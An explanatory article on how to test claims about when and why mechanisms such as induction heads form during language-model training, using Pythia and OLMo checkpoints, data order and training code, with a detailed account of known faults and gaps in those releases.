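# Testing claims about how language models develop, using Pythia and OLMo checkpoints and training data

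## What a developmental claim says and what is needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the weights by hand or knows in advance what they will compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out what they compute. Most of their results describe a finished model, for example that one component copies names forward and another responds to French. Developmental claims are about when things inside a model formed during training, in what order they formed, or which properties of the training text made them form.

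*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) criticises most analyses of this kind for covering a single model, and often a single saved copy of it. Such work can explain why a model gave a certain answer to a certain input, but not why the model came to behave that way. To explain that, an outsider needs copies of the model saved during training and a record of the text it had been trained on by each point. Developers seldom publish either, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes both for its Pythia models, as does the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for its OLMo models.

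### Training in plain words

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before training, its weights are random, and so are its guesses. During training, the model receives long stretches of text and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty for each guess is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties. A program called the optimizer then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Each update is called a step, and in the current Pythia suite a step uses 2,097,152 tokens. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes the updates as aiming to "hopefully" improve prediction in the kinds of context the model has met.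 Any mechanism for grammar or copying that develops is a by-product, because the training procedure doesn't specify either one.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one training step, and the checkpoint grid is the set of steps with saved copies. The data order is the exact sequence in which the model processed its training text. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed follow the same recipe but have different training histories.

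Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, its activations, that passes up through the layers, and each component adds its output to the list. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as "this is a surname". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that turning the feature up or down changes what the model does. A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it (remove or overwrite its output) and see what the model loses.

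### How an induction head works

The induction head is the component with the best-known developmental history. Suppose each word in the string "Vera Lund opened the letter. Then Vera" is one token. Most readers would expect "Lund" next, even if they had never seen the name before. In the usual notation, "Vera" is A and "Lund" is B, and an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again after an earlier A B.

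This takes two heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it forward, so the activations at "Lund" encode both "Lund" and the fact that "Vera" came before it. The induction head is in the later layer. At the second "Vera", it attends to the earlier position whose activations show that the preceding token was "Vera". That position is "Lund", and the head copies "Lund" into the prediction.

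A single head could not do this, because a head decides how much to attend from one position to another by comparing only the activations at those two positions. In the first layer, the activations at "Lund" contain no information about the word before it, so the second "Vera" has nothing to match. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, which is why transformers with only one layer never form induction heads.

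*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and it must make that token more likely. The tokens are random so that a head that has only memorised that "Lund" often follows "Vera" will fail the test. In practice, heads score along a continuum, so whether a model "has" induction heads at some step depends partly on the researcher's choice of cutoff.

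### Five kinds of developmental claim

The table gives the general form of each kind of claim. X and Y stand for things inside the model or abilities it has, and Z stands for something in the training text.

| Claim | Form | Material an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Date | X formed between two given steps | Final weights and a dense checkpoint grid; several seeds, if the date is to hold beyond one run |
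| Order | X formed before Y | Final weights, a checkpoint grid finer than the interval between X and Y, several seeds |
| Coincidence | X and Y changed in the same window | Dense checkpoint grid, data order, several seeds |
| Cause | The formation of X brought about Y | An early checkpoint, training code with optimizer state, data order, several seeds |
| Data dependence | X forms earlier or more strongly the more often Z occurs | Checkpoint grid, searchable corpus, data order; training code for the causal version |

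Some developmental claims give a date for when a mechanism forms. For example, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. To check such a date, researchers usually work out the mechanism in the final weights, turn it into a score, and compute the score at every earlier checkpoint. They have to score all the heads because *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that different heads may do the same job at different times. The date's precision then depends on the spacing between checkpoints. At Pythia's number of tokens per step, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to about steps 1,190 to 2,380. If checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps, only the one at step 2,000 would fall in that range. That is enough to confirm the date roughly, but far too little to tell whether the heads appeared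 all at once or over a thousand steps.

Some developmental claims are about order. Biderman and colleagues, for example, cite a 2019 result by Saphra and Lopez that representations of syntax develop before those of semantics. If both develop between the same two consecutive checkpoints, nobody can tell which came first. Even with more closely spaced checkpoints, the apparent order can depend on the choice of measure. A score that counts only perfectly correct answers can stay at zero for a long time while the probability of the right answer climbs steadily, so anything dated with that score will seem late and sudden. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some of the abrupt "emergent" abilities in the literature, though not all of them, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in model internals. Anyone with the checkpoints can change the measure and check whether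 the order stays the same.

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in the same window of training in which their models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier material in the prompt to predict later material. This timing doesn't show that one change caused the other, because both could have a common cause. All the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, except for some small models trained on a different dataset, which showed the same pattern. With the data order, an outsider can look up what a model was trained on during the window. Runs with other seeds would show whether the two changes still happen together when the text comes in a different order.

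Testing a claim about **cause** requires changing the training, because observing checkpoints can't establish cause, however closely spaced they are. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), who had noticed that attention heads tracking syntax appeared suddenly, shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. They changed the training so that these heads appeared at a different time. Suppressing the syntactic structure delayed the grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the structure led to the ability. A common design for such work is the forked run, in which researchers restart training several times from one checkpoint, change a single factor, and compare the results. They need the training code, the remaining data in its original order, and the optimizer state (the running averages of past updates that most optimizers keep alongside the weights).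 Without the optimizer state, a restarted run is not quite a continuation of the original.

**Data dependence.** Chang and colleagues (2024, summarised in the survey by Barez and colleagues) tracked predictions for one million held-out tokens through five training runs and found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Testing such a claim requires counting how often tokens or phrases occur in the training data, and a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens needs an index for this. A suffix array, for example, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a program can find all occurrences of a phrase without reading the whole corpus. The data order matters too, because the relevant count for a checkpoint at step 10,000 includes only the data used up to that step.

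The claim that training data caused a behavior can mean two things, and Biderman and colleagues say much of the literature confuses them. It can be about what would happen on average if developers reshuffled the text and trained again, or about how a particular example affected this particular model. These effects can differ because text that comes late in training has a larger influence than text that comes early. Frequent tokens may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as occurring in easier sentences, so separating the effect of frequency from the effects of those differences requires training on altered data.

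### Why the final model cannot settle them

Dates, orders and coincidences are facts about intermediate states, which the final weights do not record. Many histories could have led to the same endpoint. Naomi Saphra gives an example from her own work in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run was trapped in its own region of weight space, but one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that had not yet reached the better solution. The finished classifiers were compatible with both explanations. Checkpoints more or less settled the question in favour of the first, because models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some did move to the better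 cluster.

A component can also survive in the final model after it has stopped being useful. Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons, single units that respond to one class of output. Researchers once thought these neurons were a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that they damage performance, and a study of training by Ranadive and colleagues (2023) explained them as a remnant of an early phase. In some small synthetic settings, in-context learning instead arises and then disappears before training ends, so someone with only the last checkpoint would have no reason to suspect it had existed.

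Ablating parts of a finished model also does not show how an ability developed. If the model fails at a task when a researcher removes an induction head, it depends on that head now, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not follow that the head's formation produced the ability. Claims about data dependence are nearly as hard to test with a finished model. Comparing the model with a corpus can show that it does best on common material, but not what effect the frequency of that material had during training.

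None of this counts against claims about only the finished model. Saphra concedes in The Gradient that static weights are enough to show that certain neurons respond to certain properties, much as people knew that eyes see long before anyone knew about evolution.

Checkpoints are of limited use to science if they stay inside one company. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. A reader who has only the resulting plots can check that the argument follows from them, but cannot try a stricter cutoff, score a component that the study left out, or look at the text the model was training on when the curve changed direction. The reader could train or borrow a different model, but if it behaves differently, the developer can always attribute the discrepancy to differences between the models, and may well be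 right.

### Three ways to test a claim again

Re-running the original analysis means computing the same quantities again from the same checkpoints. This reveals programming errors, arbitrary cutoffs and jumps that vanish under another measure, but not accidents of the particular training run, because those are in the checkpoints and will reappear every time.

If repeating the analysis on checkpoints of another size, seed or family gives the same result, the claim extends to those models. A different result is harder to interpret, because two families usually differ in corpus, tokens per step and architecture, and any of these could be responsible. Runs that differ only in seed are much easier to interpret, but a seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so one cannot tell which mattered unless the developers varied them separately.

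Retraining, either from the beginning or from a saved checkpoint, produces a new training history and is the only re-test that can address cause directly. The choice of starting point affects the result. Barez and colleagues describe work by Frankle and colleagues (2020), who restarted training from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise in the updates. Runs that split early could end in different regions of weight space, while runs that split later tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path along which the loss stayed low. A change made late in training may therefore show no effect, even if it would have had a large effect at the start. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, so developers who publish several seeds save other researchers some of that work.

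### A narrower use of the name

Many people use "developmental interpretability" for any study of how structure forms during training. The phrase also names a specific research programme, set out in July 2023 in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which studies stages of training through the geometry of the loss as a function of the weights. At a degenerate point, the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The programme's main instrument, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how degenerate a point is. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at that point. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights, λ equals d/2. Degeneracy lowers λ, so a solution with a low λ is in effect simpler than its number of weights suggests.

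The instrument is based on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics in which learning proceeds by sudden shifts between qualitatively different solutions. The conjecture is that the abrupt changes people see in training are shifts of this kind. It remains a conjecture because the theory describes a probability distribution over weights, while a training run follows a single path, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges that the connection is unclear. The paper also lists ways the programme could fail, including the possibility that large structures such as induction heads form in sudden transitions but almost everything else accumulates gradually.

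*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked λ alongside structure and behaviour in transformers in two learning settings, and reported preliminary evidence that changes in degeneracy accompany changes in what the model has learned. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events after the fact, and nobody has used λ to predict a transition. This research depends on checkpoints as much as circuit analysis does, and the survey says they remain difficult to obtain.

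## What Pythia released, and the faults found in it since

EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could compare models with one another and with their own earlier states. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, put consistency between the models ahead of the best performance from each. The suite has eight sizes, from 70 million weights (70M) to 12 billion (12B), and EleutherAI trained one model of each size on each of two corpora. The first corpus is the Pile, 825 GiB of English text that EleutherAI had assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. The second is the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. All sixteen models have the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same number of training steps.

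| Size | Layers | Heads per layer | Weights outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 1.21 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2.52 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 6.44 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 11.3 billion |

The size in a model's name includes its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into activations and activations back into scores for each token. Embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the 70M model but only about 4% of the 12B model, so the developers recommend comparing sizes by the last column. The 1B model is awkward for studies of attention heads because it has only 128, while the much smaller 410M model has 384. The 1B model's heads are also two to four times as wide as those of the other sizes.

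Every Pythia model processes the same number of tokens per training step, which is four to eight times the usual amount for models with fewer than a billion weights. The small models trained without trouble, but they made far fewer updates per token than most small models do, so the step at which a change appears in Pythia does not apply to other model families.

EleutherAI has since added 14M and 31M models to the suite for researchers working on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into features). It also trained the five smallest sizes again with nine more seeds each.

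### The checkpoint grid in tokens

Each of the sixteen models has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, before any training, ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. No other public suite had nearly as many at the time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues counted the checkpoints of the least-documented model in each rival suite and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT.

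A step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so after s steps a model has processed

s × 1,024 × 2,048 = s × 2,097,152 tokens.

Step 512 therefore corresponds to 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 to 2.10 billion and step 10,000 to 21 billion. The last step, 143,000, corresponds to 299,892,736,000 tokens, which papers usually round to 300 billion. A billion tokens is about 477 steps.

Between steps 1 and 2,000, the step number roughly doubles from each Pythia checkpoint to the next. After that, checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. That gap equals half of the training completed by step 2,000, but only 1% of the training completed by step 100,000. Relative to how long the model has trained, researchers can therefore date late events precisely, but early ones, such as the formation of induction heads, only roughly.

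### Deduplicated models and retrained models

Two labels in the models' names cause confusion. "Deduped" refers to the corpus, and "v0" refers to an earlier round of training. EleutherAI trained all eight sizes on both corpora in both rounds, so each size exists in four versions.

To make the deduplicated corpus, EleutherAI removed near-duplicate documents using a similarity threshold of 0.87, where 1 means identical. This left 207 billion tokens, compared with 334 billion in the full Pile. Both the standard and deduplicated models train for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The standard models therefore see about 90% of the full Pile, while the deduplicated models go through their smaller corpus about 1.45 times, starting their second pass near step 98,700.

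Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, put the end of the first pass at step 95,000 instead. The difference of 3,700 steps, or nearly 8 billion tokens, is too large to come from rounding in the 207 billion figure. Finding the first repeated sequence in the data files would settle the exact boundary. Until then, it is safer not to assign the checkpoints between 95,000 and 99,000 to either pass. The boundary matters because changes inside a deduplicated model after that point may come from repetition. The developers found no sign that the second pass harmed benchmark scores, though, and no clear benefit from deduplication either.

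EleutherAI retrained the whole suite because it decided that the preliminary models it had published differed across sizes in ways it could have controlled. On 31 March 2023 it overwrote the old models (v0) with the new ones (v1), but the old ones remain available under names ending in "v0".

| | v0 | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | About 4.2 million at 160M, 410M and 1.4B; 2.1 million at the other sizes | 2.1 million at every size |
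| Checkpoints below the label "step1000" | None | Step 0 and the powers of two up to 512 |
| Lowest learning rate (how far the optimizer moves the weights) | 10% of the starting rate up to 2.8B; zero at 6.9B and 12B | 10% of the maximum at every size |
| Computation of attention | Ordinary code | Flash Attention, a faster method |

According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the two versions do equally well on benchmarks. Equal scores are weak evidence that they developed the same way, because two models can reach the same score after forming their attention heads at different steps. The learning-rate change between versions also matters for claims about development. In v0, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the two largest models but not for the smaller ones, so a late difference between large and small models might have nothing to do with size.

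The step labels of three v0 models are misleading. According to EleutherAI's README, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the three models with the larger batch trained for 71,500 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 500. EleutherAI then doubled the labels to match the other sizes. The v0 checkpoint of the 1.4B model called "step1000" is therefore from step 500, although the model had processed the same 2.1 billion tokens as the others at that label. Graphs of these models against tokens are correct, but graphs that use the labels as update counts place every checkpoint at twice its true step, and so give the wrong answer about how many updates a mechanism takes to form.

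Papers from early 2023 also need to be checked for which model names they use. In January of that year, EleutherAI renamed all the models so that the sizes in their names included embedding parameters, and "19M" became "70M" and "1.3B" became "1.4B". The weights stayed the same, except in one model, which EleutherAI replaced because a typo had made it smaller than intended.

### What one data order allows, and what it costs

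Within each corpus, all eight model sizes train on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI publishes the text as files of tokens, along with a script that rebuilds the batches and writes out their token sequences for a chosen range of training steps. Neighbouring checkpoints on the later grid are 1,000 batches, or 1,024,000 sequences, apart, and listing those sequences is not enough to identify which ones caused a change in the model.

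This makes several kinds of test possible. Researchers can count how often a term had occurred by a given checkpoint, as EleutherAI did in its study of term frequency, or restart training on the same text with a single edit, as it did when it changed pronouns. They can also estimate the effect of a batch without retraining. Lesci and colleagues measure how the probability a model assigns to some sequences changes between just before it trains on them and a later point, then subtract the change over the same period on text outside the training data. The result is an estimate of the effect of training on those sequences. The method requires knowing when the model processed each sequence.

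The shared data order also makes models of different sizes easier to compare. If the 410M and 1.4B models differ at step 5,000, the training text cannot be the reason, because both have processed the same batches.

Agreement between sizes is weaker evidence for the same reason. Suppose induction heads appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 at all eight sizes. Every transformer may form them after a few billion tokens, or those thousand batches may have contained a lot of repetitive text, such as logs or templates, which rewards copying. All eight models trained on the same batches at the same steps, so on this point their agreement counts as one observation. They also share a seed, a tokenizer and a training schedule. Agreement between a standard model and its deduplicated twin is better evidence because their batches differ, although the two corpora overlap heavily. The extra seeds allow a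 stronger test still, but only for models up to 410M parameters.

A sequence in the rebuilt batches can also contain the end of one document and the start of an unrelated one, because EleutherAI joined documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of 2,049 tokens. Each piece is one token longer than the model's input, so that every input token has a next token to predict. Attention can reach across the join between documents, which an end-of-document token normally marks. According to an open user report in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, the deduplicated files contain no such tokens. If so, a researcher who wants to know whether a name repeats within one document or by accident across two would have to find the joins some other way.

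### The 2.8B models

Tests that use Pythia's training data depend on each checkpoint matching the text it is said to have been trained on, and for the deduplicated 2.8B model that match is in doubt. Researchers tracing the origins of open models came to suspect that EleutherAI had trained this model on the wrong data. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a first-hand account on a personal site, describes a test that restarted training from the model's published step 0, on the standard Pile and on the deduplicated one, and measured how far the new weights were from the published ones. In every set-up that tried both corpora, the run on the standard Pile ended closer to the published weights. With sixteen GPUs, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one.

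As a control, the author did the same with the 70M deduplicated model, whose training nobody had questioned. The deduplicated corpus was closer, as expected, with a distance of 113 at step 1,000 compared with 122 for the standard Pile.

The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that EleutherAI trained the 2.8B deduplicated model on the standard Pile, which may be slightly generous. No run reproduced the published weights exactly, and the gap between the two corpora was only about a tenth of the error that remained. In another of the author's tests, the 70M model was 5.14 from the published weights at step 128 when trained on a differently shuffled version of the correct corpus, and 5.06 away when trained on the wrong corpus. Distance evidently depends on how the text is arranged as well as on which corpus it comes from, so a small gap at 2.8B is weaker evidence of a wrong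 corpus than it looks.

It might be easier to determine which data order the 2.8B model used from its predictions than from its weights. A model should predict text from its most recent batches slightly better than comparable text it has never processed. At the 2.8B checkpoints, this difference should appear for only one of the two data orders. Until this is checked, researchers can't assume that the batch script returns the text this model trained on.

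The same author found a simpler fault in the standard 2.8B model. In its current repository, two of the weight files are the same at every checkpoint and almost identical to the final deduplicated model, and a third set of files contains the deduplicated model's weights for the matching step. Depending on which format the software loads, every mechanism would seem to exist from the start of training, or the standard and deduplicated corpora would seem to produce exactly the same development. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the account appeared, but results from earlier downloads need checking.

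Researchers who retrain a Pythia model with few GPUs have to feed each batch through in pieces and add up the results, and computers round sums differently depending on the order of the terms. Going from 32 pieces to 8 reduced the distance on the standard Pile from 3.75 to 2.36. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs and no splitting. Small differences grow with further training. In the 70M control, the rerun started from the same weights as the published model, but by step 1,000 the similarity between their weights (1 meaning the same direction) had fallen to 0.93. A researcher who retrains on altered text should therefore also rerun the original text on the same machines and compare the two new models with each other.

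### Number formats and starting weights

EleutherAI trained all the models except the 1B in fp16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above 65,504 and loses very small ones. The 1B model's loss jumped late in training when it was trained in fp16. EleutherAI could not fix the problem, so it trained that model in bf16, which covers a much wider range with less precision. The 1B model differs from neighbouring sizes in both its number format and the shape of its attention heads, and either difference could cause a kink at 1B in a trend across sizes.

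fp16 may have caused trouble elsewhere. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, mention a "known issue" with Pythia's fp16 training and run every model in 32-bit precision for that reason. One user reports, in the issue list on Ecosyste.ms, that the 160M model gives unreasonable logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities. EleutherAI itself noted, when it announced v1, that Flash Attention seemed to have affected the range of the models' outputs in some cases. All this would fit with numbers growing too large for the format, but none of it shows that this happened. Loading a model in 32-bit precision prevents new errors of this kind during analysis. It cannot undo errors that affected the updates during training.

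The 70M and 160M models, the two smallest of the original sizes, take the least compute to study, but they also suffer from training instability, according to Godey and colleagues (2024). Lesci and colleagues cite this finding and suggest it as a reason why these two models predict memorisation in the 12B model less well than the other sizes do.

The two largest Pythia models, 6.9B and 12B, may have started from random weights that were initialised differently from those of the six smaller models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe a single initialisation method for the whole suite, but an open issue in the repository reports an inconsistency at 6.9B. Pythia Paths, a personal page, extends the claim to 12B and attributes both cases to a value missing from the configuration files. The issue list has no entry for 12B, so the page is the only source for that claim, though anyone can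 compare the published configuration files. If both claims are right, the two largest models differ from the others in initialisation as well as size, which matters because claims about scale depend heavily on them. Differences in starting weights are most likely to show early in training, where the grid was meant to help.

### Files that changed under the same name

Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, stores each Pythia checkpoint as a branch with a name such as "step3000". The owner of a branch can replace its files without changing its name. EleutherAI did this to the whole suite when it replaced v0 with v1, so the same line of code could load different weights in February and April 2023. Similarly, the names of the 14M and 31M models for a time pointed to models trained on the deduplicated corpus.

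Users also reported that the 12B model had no checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 32,000, that the step 32,000 checkpoint of the deduplicated 12B model might contain an error, and that a 6.9B checkpoint was missing. EleutherAI has closed these reports. If it closed them by uploading new files, studies from before and after the upload may get different results just because the files changed.

Other reported faults may be harmless. One user found that the weights at step 0 and step 1 were identical in all the models. This is expected if the learning rate starts from zero, because the first update then changes nothing. The grid would then have one fewer useful checkpoint than it seems to. The model card describes the default branch, "main", as identical to step 143,000. But according to Pythia Paths, for the deduplicated 70M model their files match in one format but not the other, possibly because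 somebody converted the weights again later.

These faults are a reason to record more than a branch name. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository a fixed commit identifier, and a checksum shows whether two files are identical. Comparing the checksums of two distant checkpoints takes minutes and would have revealed the unchanging 2.8B files.

### Getting the training text

The token files have stayed available for longer than the original text. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* holds the standard corpus on Hugging Face in 21 parts of about 30 GB each, roughly 600 GB in all, and a matching dataset holds the deduplicated corpus. In March 2026 the card for another EleutherAI dataset, *pile preshuffled seeds*, still directed users to both. Lesci has also reissued the deduplicated data in a more convenient format, with a batch number for every sequence. EleutherAI advises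 against retokenising the Pile, even for those who have a copy, because that could change the data order.

It is harder to confirm that the Pile is still available. In July 2026 the model card still pointed to the official website and a community mirror, with no explanation of why the original hosting had ended. The card is not a reliable guide to what still works, because Pythia Paths found that it also directs readers to an outdated folder for evaluation results.

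The token files are enough for most tests, because the published tokenizer can turn the tokens back into text. But the files do not label which of the 22 sources the text came from, which makes it hard to test a claim that a feature comes from, say, legal documents or code. Users have asked EleutherAI for a deduplicated version with these labels.

Researchers who only need to know how common a phrase is don't have to download the training data. Michaelov and colleagues took their counts from infini-gram, a public index of the Pile. Those counts cover the whole corpus, including the tenth that the standard models were not trained on and the duplicates missing from the training data for the other half of the suite. To count how often a phrase appeared before a given checkpoint, a researcher still has to go through the training batches.

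## What OLMo released, and how it differs from Pythia

Pythia's models trained on 300 billion tokens, a short run by current standards. Ai2's OLMo (Open Language Model) models train on up to twenty times as much text, so researchers can use them to check whether a result from Pythia holds in a longer, more modern run. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first OLMo models together with their training text, code and logs. EleutherAI designed Pythia for comparisons between model sizes, while Ai2 also wants its models to compete with others of their size. It has changed the training recipe with each generation to improve them, so anyone comparing two OLMo models has more differences to account for.

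### The releases

Ai2 released the first OLMo models, at 1B and 7B, in February 2024 and revised both later that year. The *OLMo-7B-0424-hf* model card lists the new 7B model, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives the checkpoints of the new 1B model. *OLMoE* describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion per token. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) covers the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers the third.

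| Release | Sizes, with pretraining tokens | Checkpoints after step 0 | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, February 2024 | 1B (2 trillion), 7B (2.46 trillion), 7B twin (2 trillion) | Every 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens | Dolma |
| Revised OLMo, April and July 2024 | 7B (2.05 trillion), 1B (3.05 trillion) | 7B from 4 billion tokens, 1B from 2 billion | Revised mix |
| OLMoE, September 2024 | 7B, 1B active (5.1 trillion) | From 20 billion tokens | OLMoE mix |
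| OLMo 2, November 2024 to April 2025 | 1B (4 trillion), 7B (3.9 trillion), 13B (5 trillion), 32B (6.06 trillion) | 7B from 0.6 billion tokens, unevenly spaced; 1B from 21 billion, or 2.1 billion in a later rerun | Same as OLMoE |
| Olmo 3, late 2025 | 7B (5.93 trillion), 32B (5.5 trillion) | 7B about every 4 billion tokens, 32B from 8.4 billion | Dolma 3 Mix |

The original 1B model's token count is uncertain. Groeneveld and colleagues give 2 trillion, but the later model card gives 3 trillion.

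Ai2 has published the training text, code and logs for every release in the table. The logs record the loss and other measurements during a run, so a researcher can check whether a sudden change inside a model coincided with a spike in the loss. For the first generation, Groeneveld and colleagues shuffled the text the same way for every run and published tools that rebuild each batch. Runs longer than 2 trillion tokens start a second pass through the text in a new order. For OLMo 2 models up to 13B, Ai2's *OLMo* repository gives the data files and configuration of each run.

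It is harder to confirm that the optimizer state is public. The repository has OLMo 2 checkpoints in Ai2's format and in Hugging Face's, but its README does not mention optimizer state. Ai2's format is more likely to include it, because software that only runs a finished model doesn't need it. Anyone planning a forked run can open one of the Ai2-format checkpoints to check.

The newest models are Olmo Hybrid, a 7B family that Ai2 (2026) announced in its March newsletter. They combine attention with linear recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, after training on 49% fewer tokens. Recurrent layers also move information between positions, so a study that scores only attention heads could miss part of how such a model copies a name forward. Ai2's later news items include new training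 code, Olmo-core 3, but no newer generation of models.

### The first few billion tokens

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) left out OLMo because checkpoints were missing. The releases later that year were little help for studying early training. Xu found that the first public checkpoint came after 2 billion tokens for the July 2024 OLMo 1B model and after 20 billion for OLMoE. Pythia 1B's first checkpoint after step 0 comes at 2 million tokens. Xu found induction heads already present in OLMoE's first checkpoint, so we know only that they formed before 20 billion tokens.

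OLMo 2 fills part of the gap, at irregular intervals. *Stage clarifications*, a question to Ai2 that the user Neelectric posted on Hugging Face, lists checkpoints of the 7B model at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, 2,000 and 2,150. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, step 150 is 0.63 billion tokens into training, rounded up to "1B" in the checkpoint's name. The four checkpoints from step 600 to step 900 cover 2.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. They fall within the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, where Pythia has only one checkpoint. If the heads formed a little later in this model, coverage would be poor, because the next listed checkpoint is at 8.4 billion tokens.

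Neelectric asked whether these checkpoints belong to the first stage of training, since their names lack the "stage1" label that others have. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) treats the one marked "1B" as the first checkpoint of pretraining. This would be easy to confirm by measuring the loss, because a model trained on less than a billion tokens predicts text far worse than one trained on 4 trillion.

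OLMo 2 1B has fewer checkpoints on Hugging Face than Ai2's description suggests. The README describes checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", and pretraining took 1,907,359 steps, which would mean more than 1,900 checkpoints. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 on Hugging Face, including those from the second stage. That total is consistent with one checkpoint every 10,000 steps in the first stage and one every 1,000 in the second. There may be more checkpoints in Ai2's own format.

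Ai2 later retrained the beginning of this model to provide the missing checkpoints. According to the model card for Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, the rerun started from the original step 0 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 of them, from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. They are 2.1 billion tokens apart, the same as Pythia's checkpoints after step 1,000, but the rerun has none between steps 0 and 1,000, where Pythia has ten. The rerun isn't an exact copy of the original run, and its performance may differ slightly, according to the card. Both repositories have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can compare the two runs' scores at those steps before substituting one for the other.

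Olmo 3 also has few checkpoints from early in training. Its 7B model has checkpoints at step 0 and then about every 4 billion tokens, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). For the 32B model, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists step 0 and then step 1,000, at 8.4 billion tokens. If the 32B model formed its induction heads as early as Olsson and colleagues' models did, its checkpoints don't show them forming.

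### Training in stages

Pythia models train on one corpus from start to finish, whereas recent OLMo models switch to different training data several times. Pretraining comes first and uses mostly web pages. Midtraining then uses much less text, which the developers selected or generated to improve particular abilities, such as mathematics. Olmo 3 next goes through long-context extension, training on long documents so that it can handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. These stages produce a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

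Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and 50 billion of long-context extension. The midtraining text is 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics and 14% questions and answers. Most of the rest is written-out reasoning or instructions with responses.

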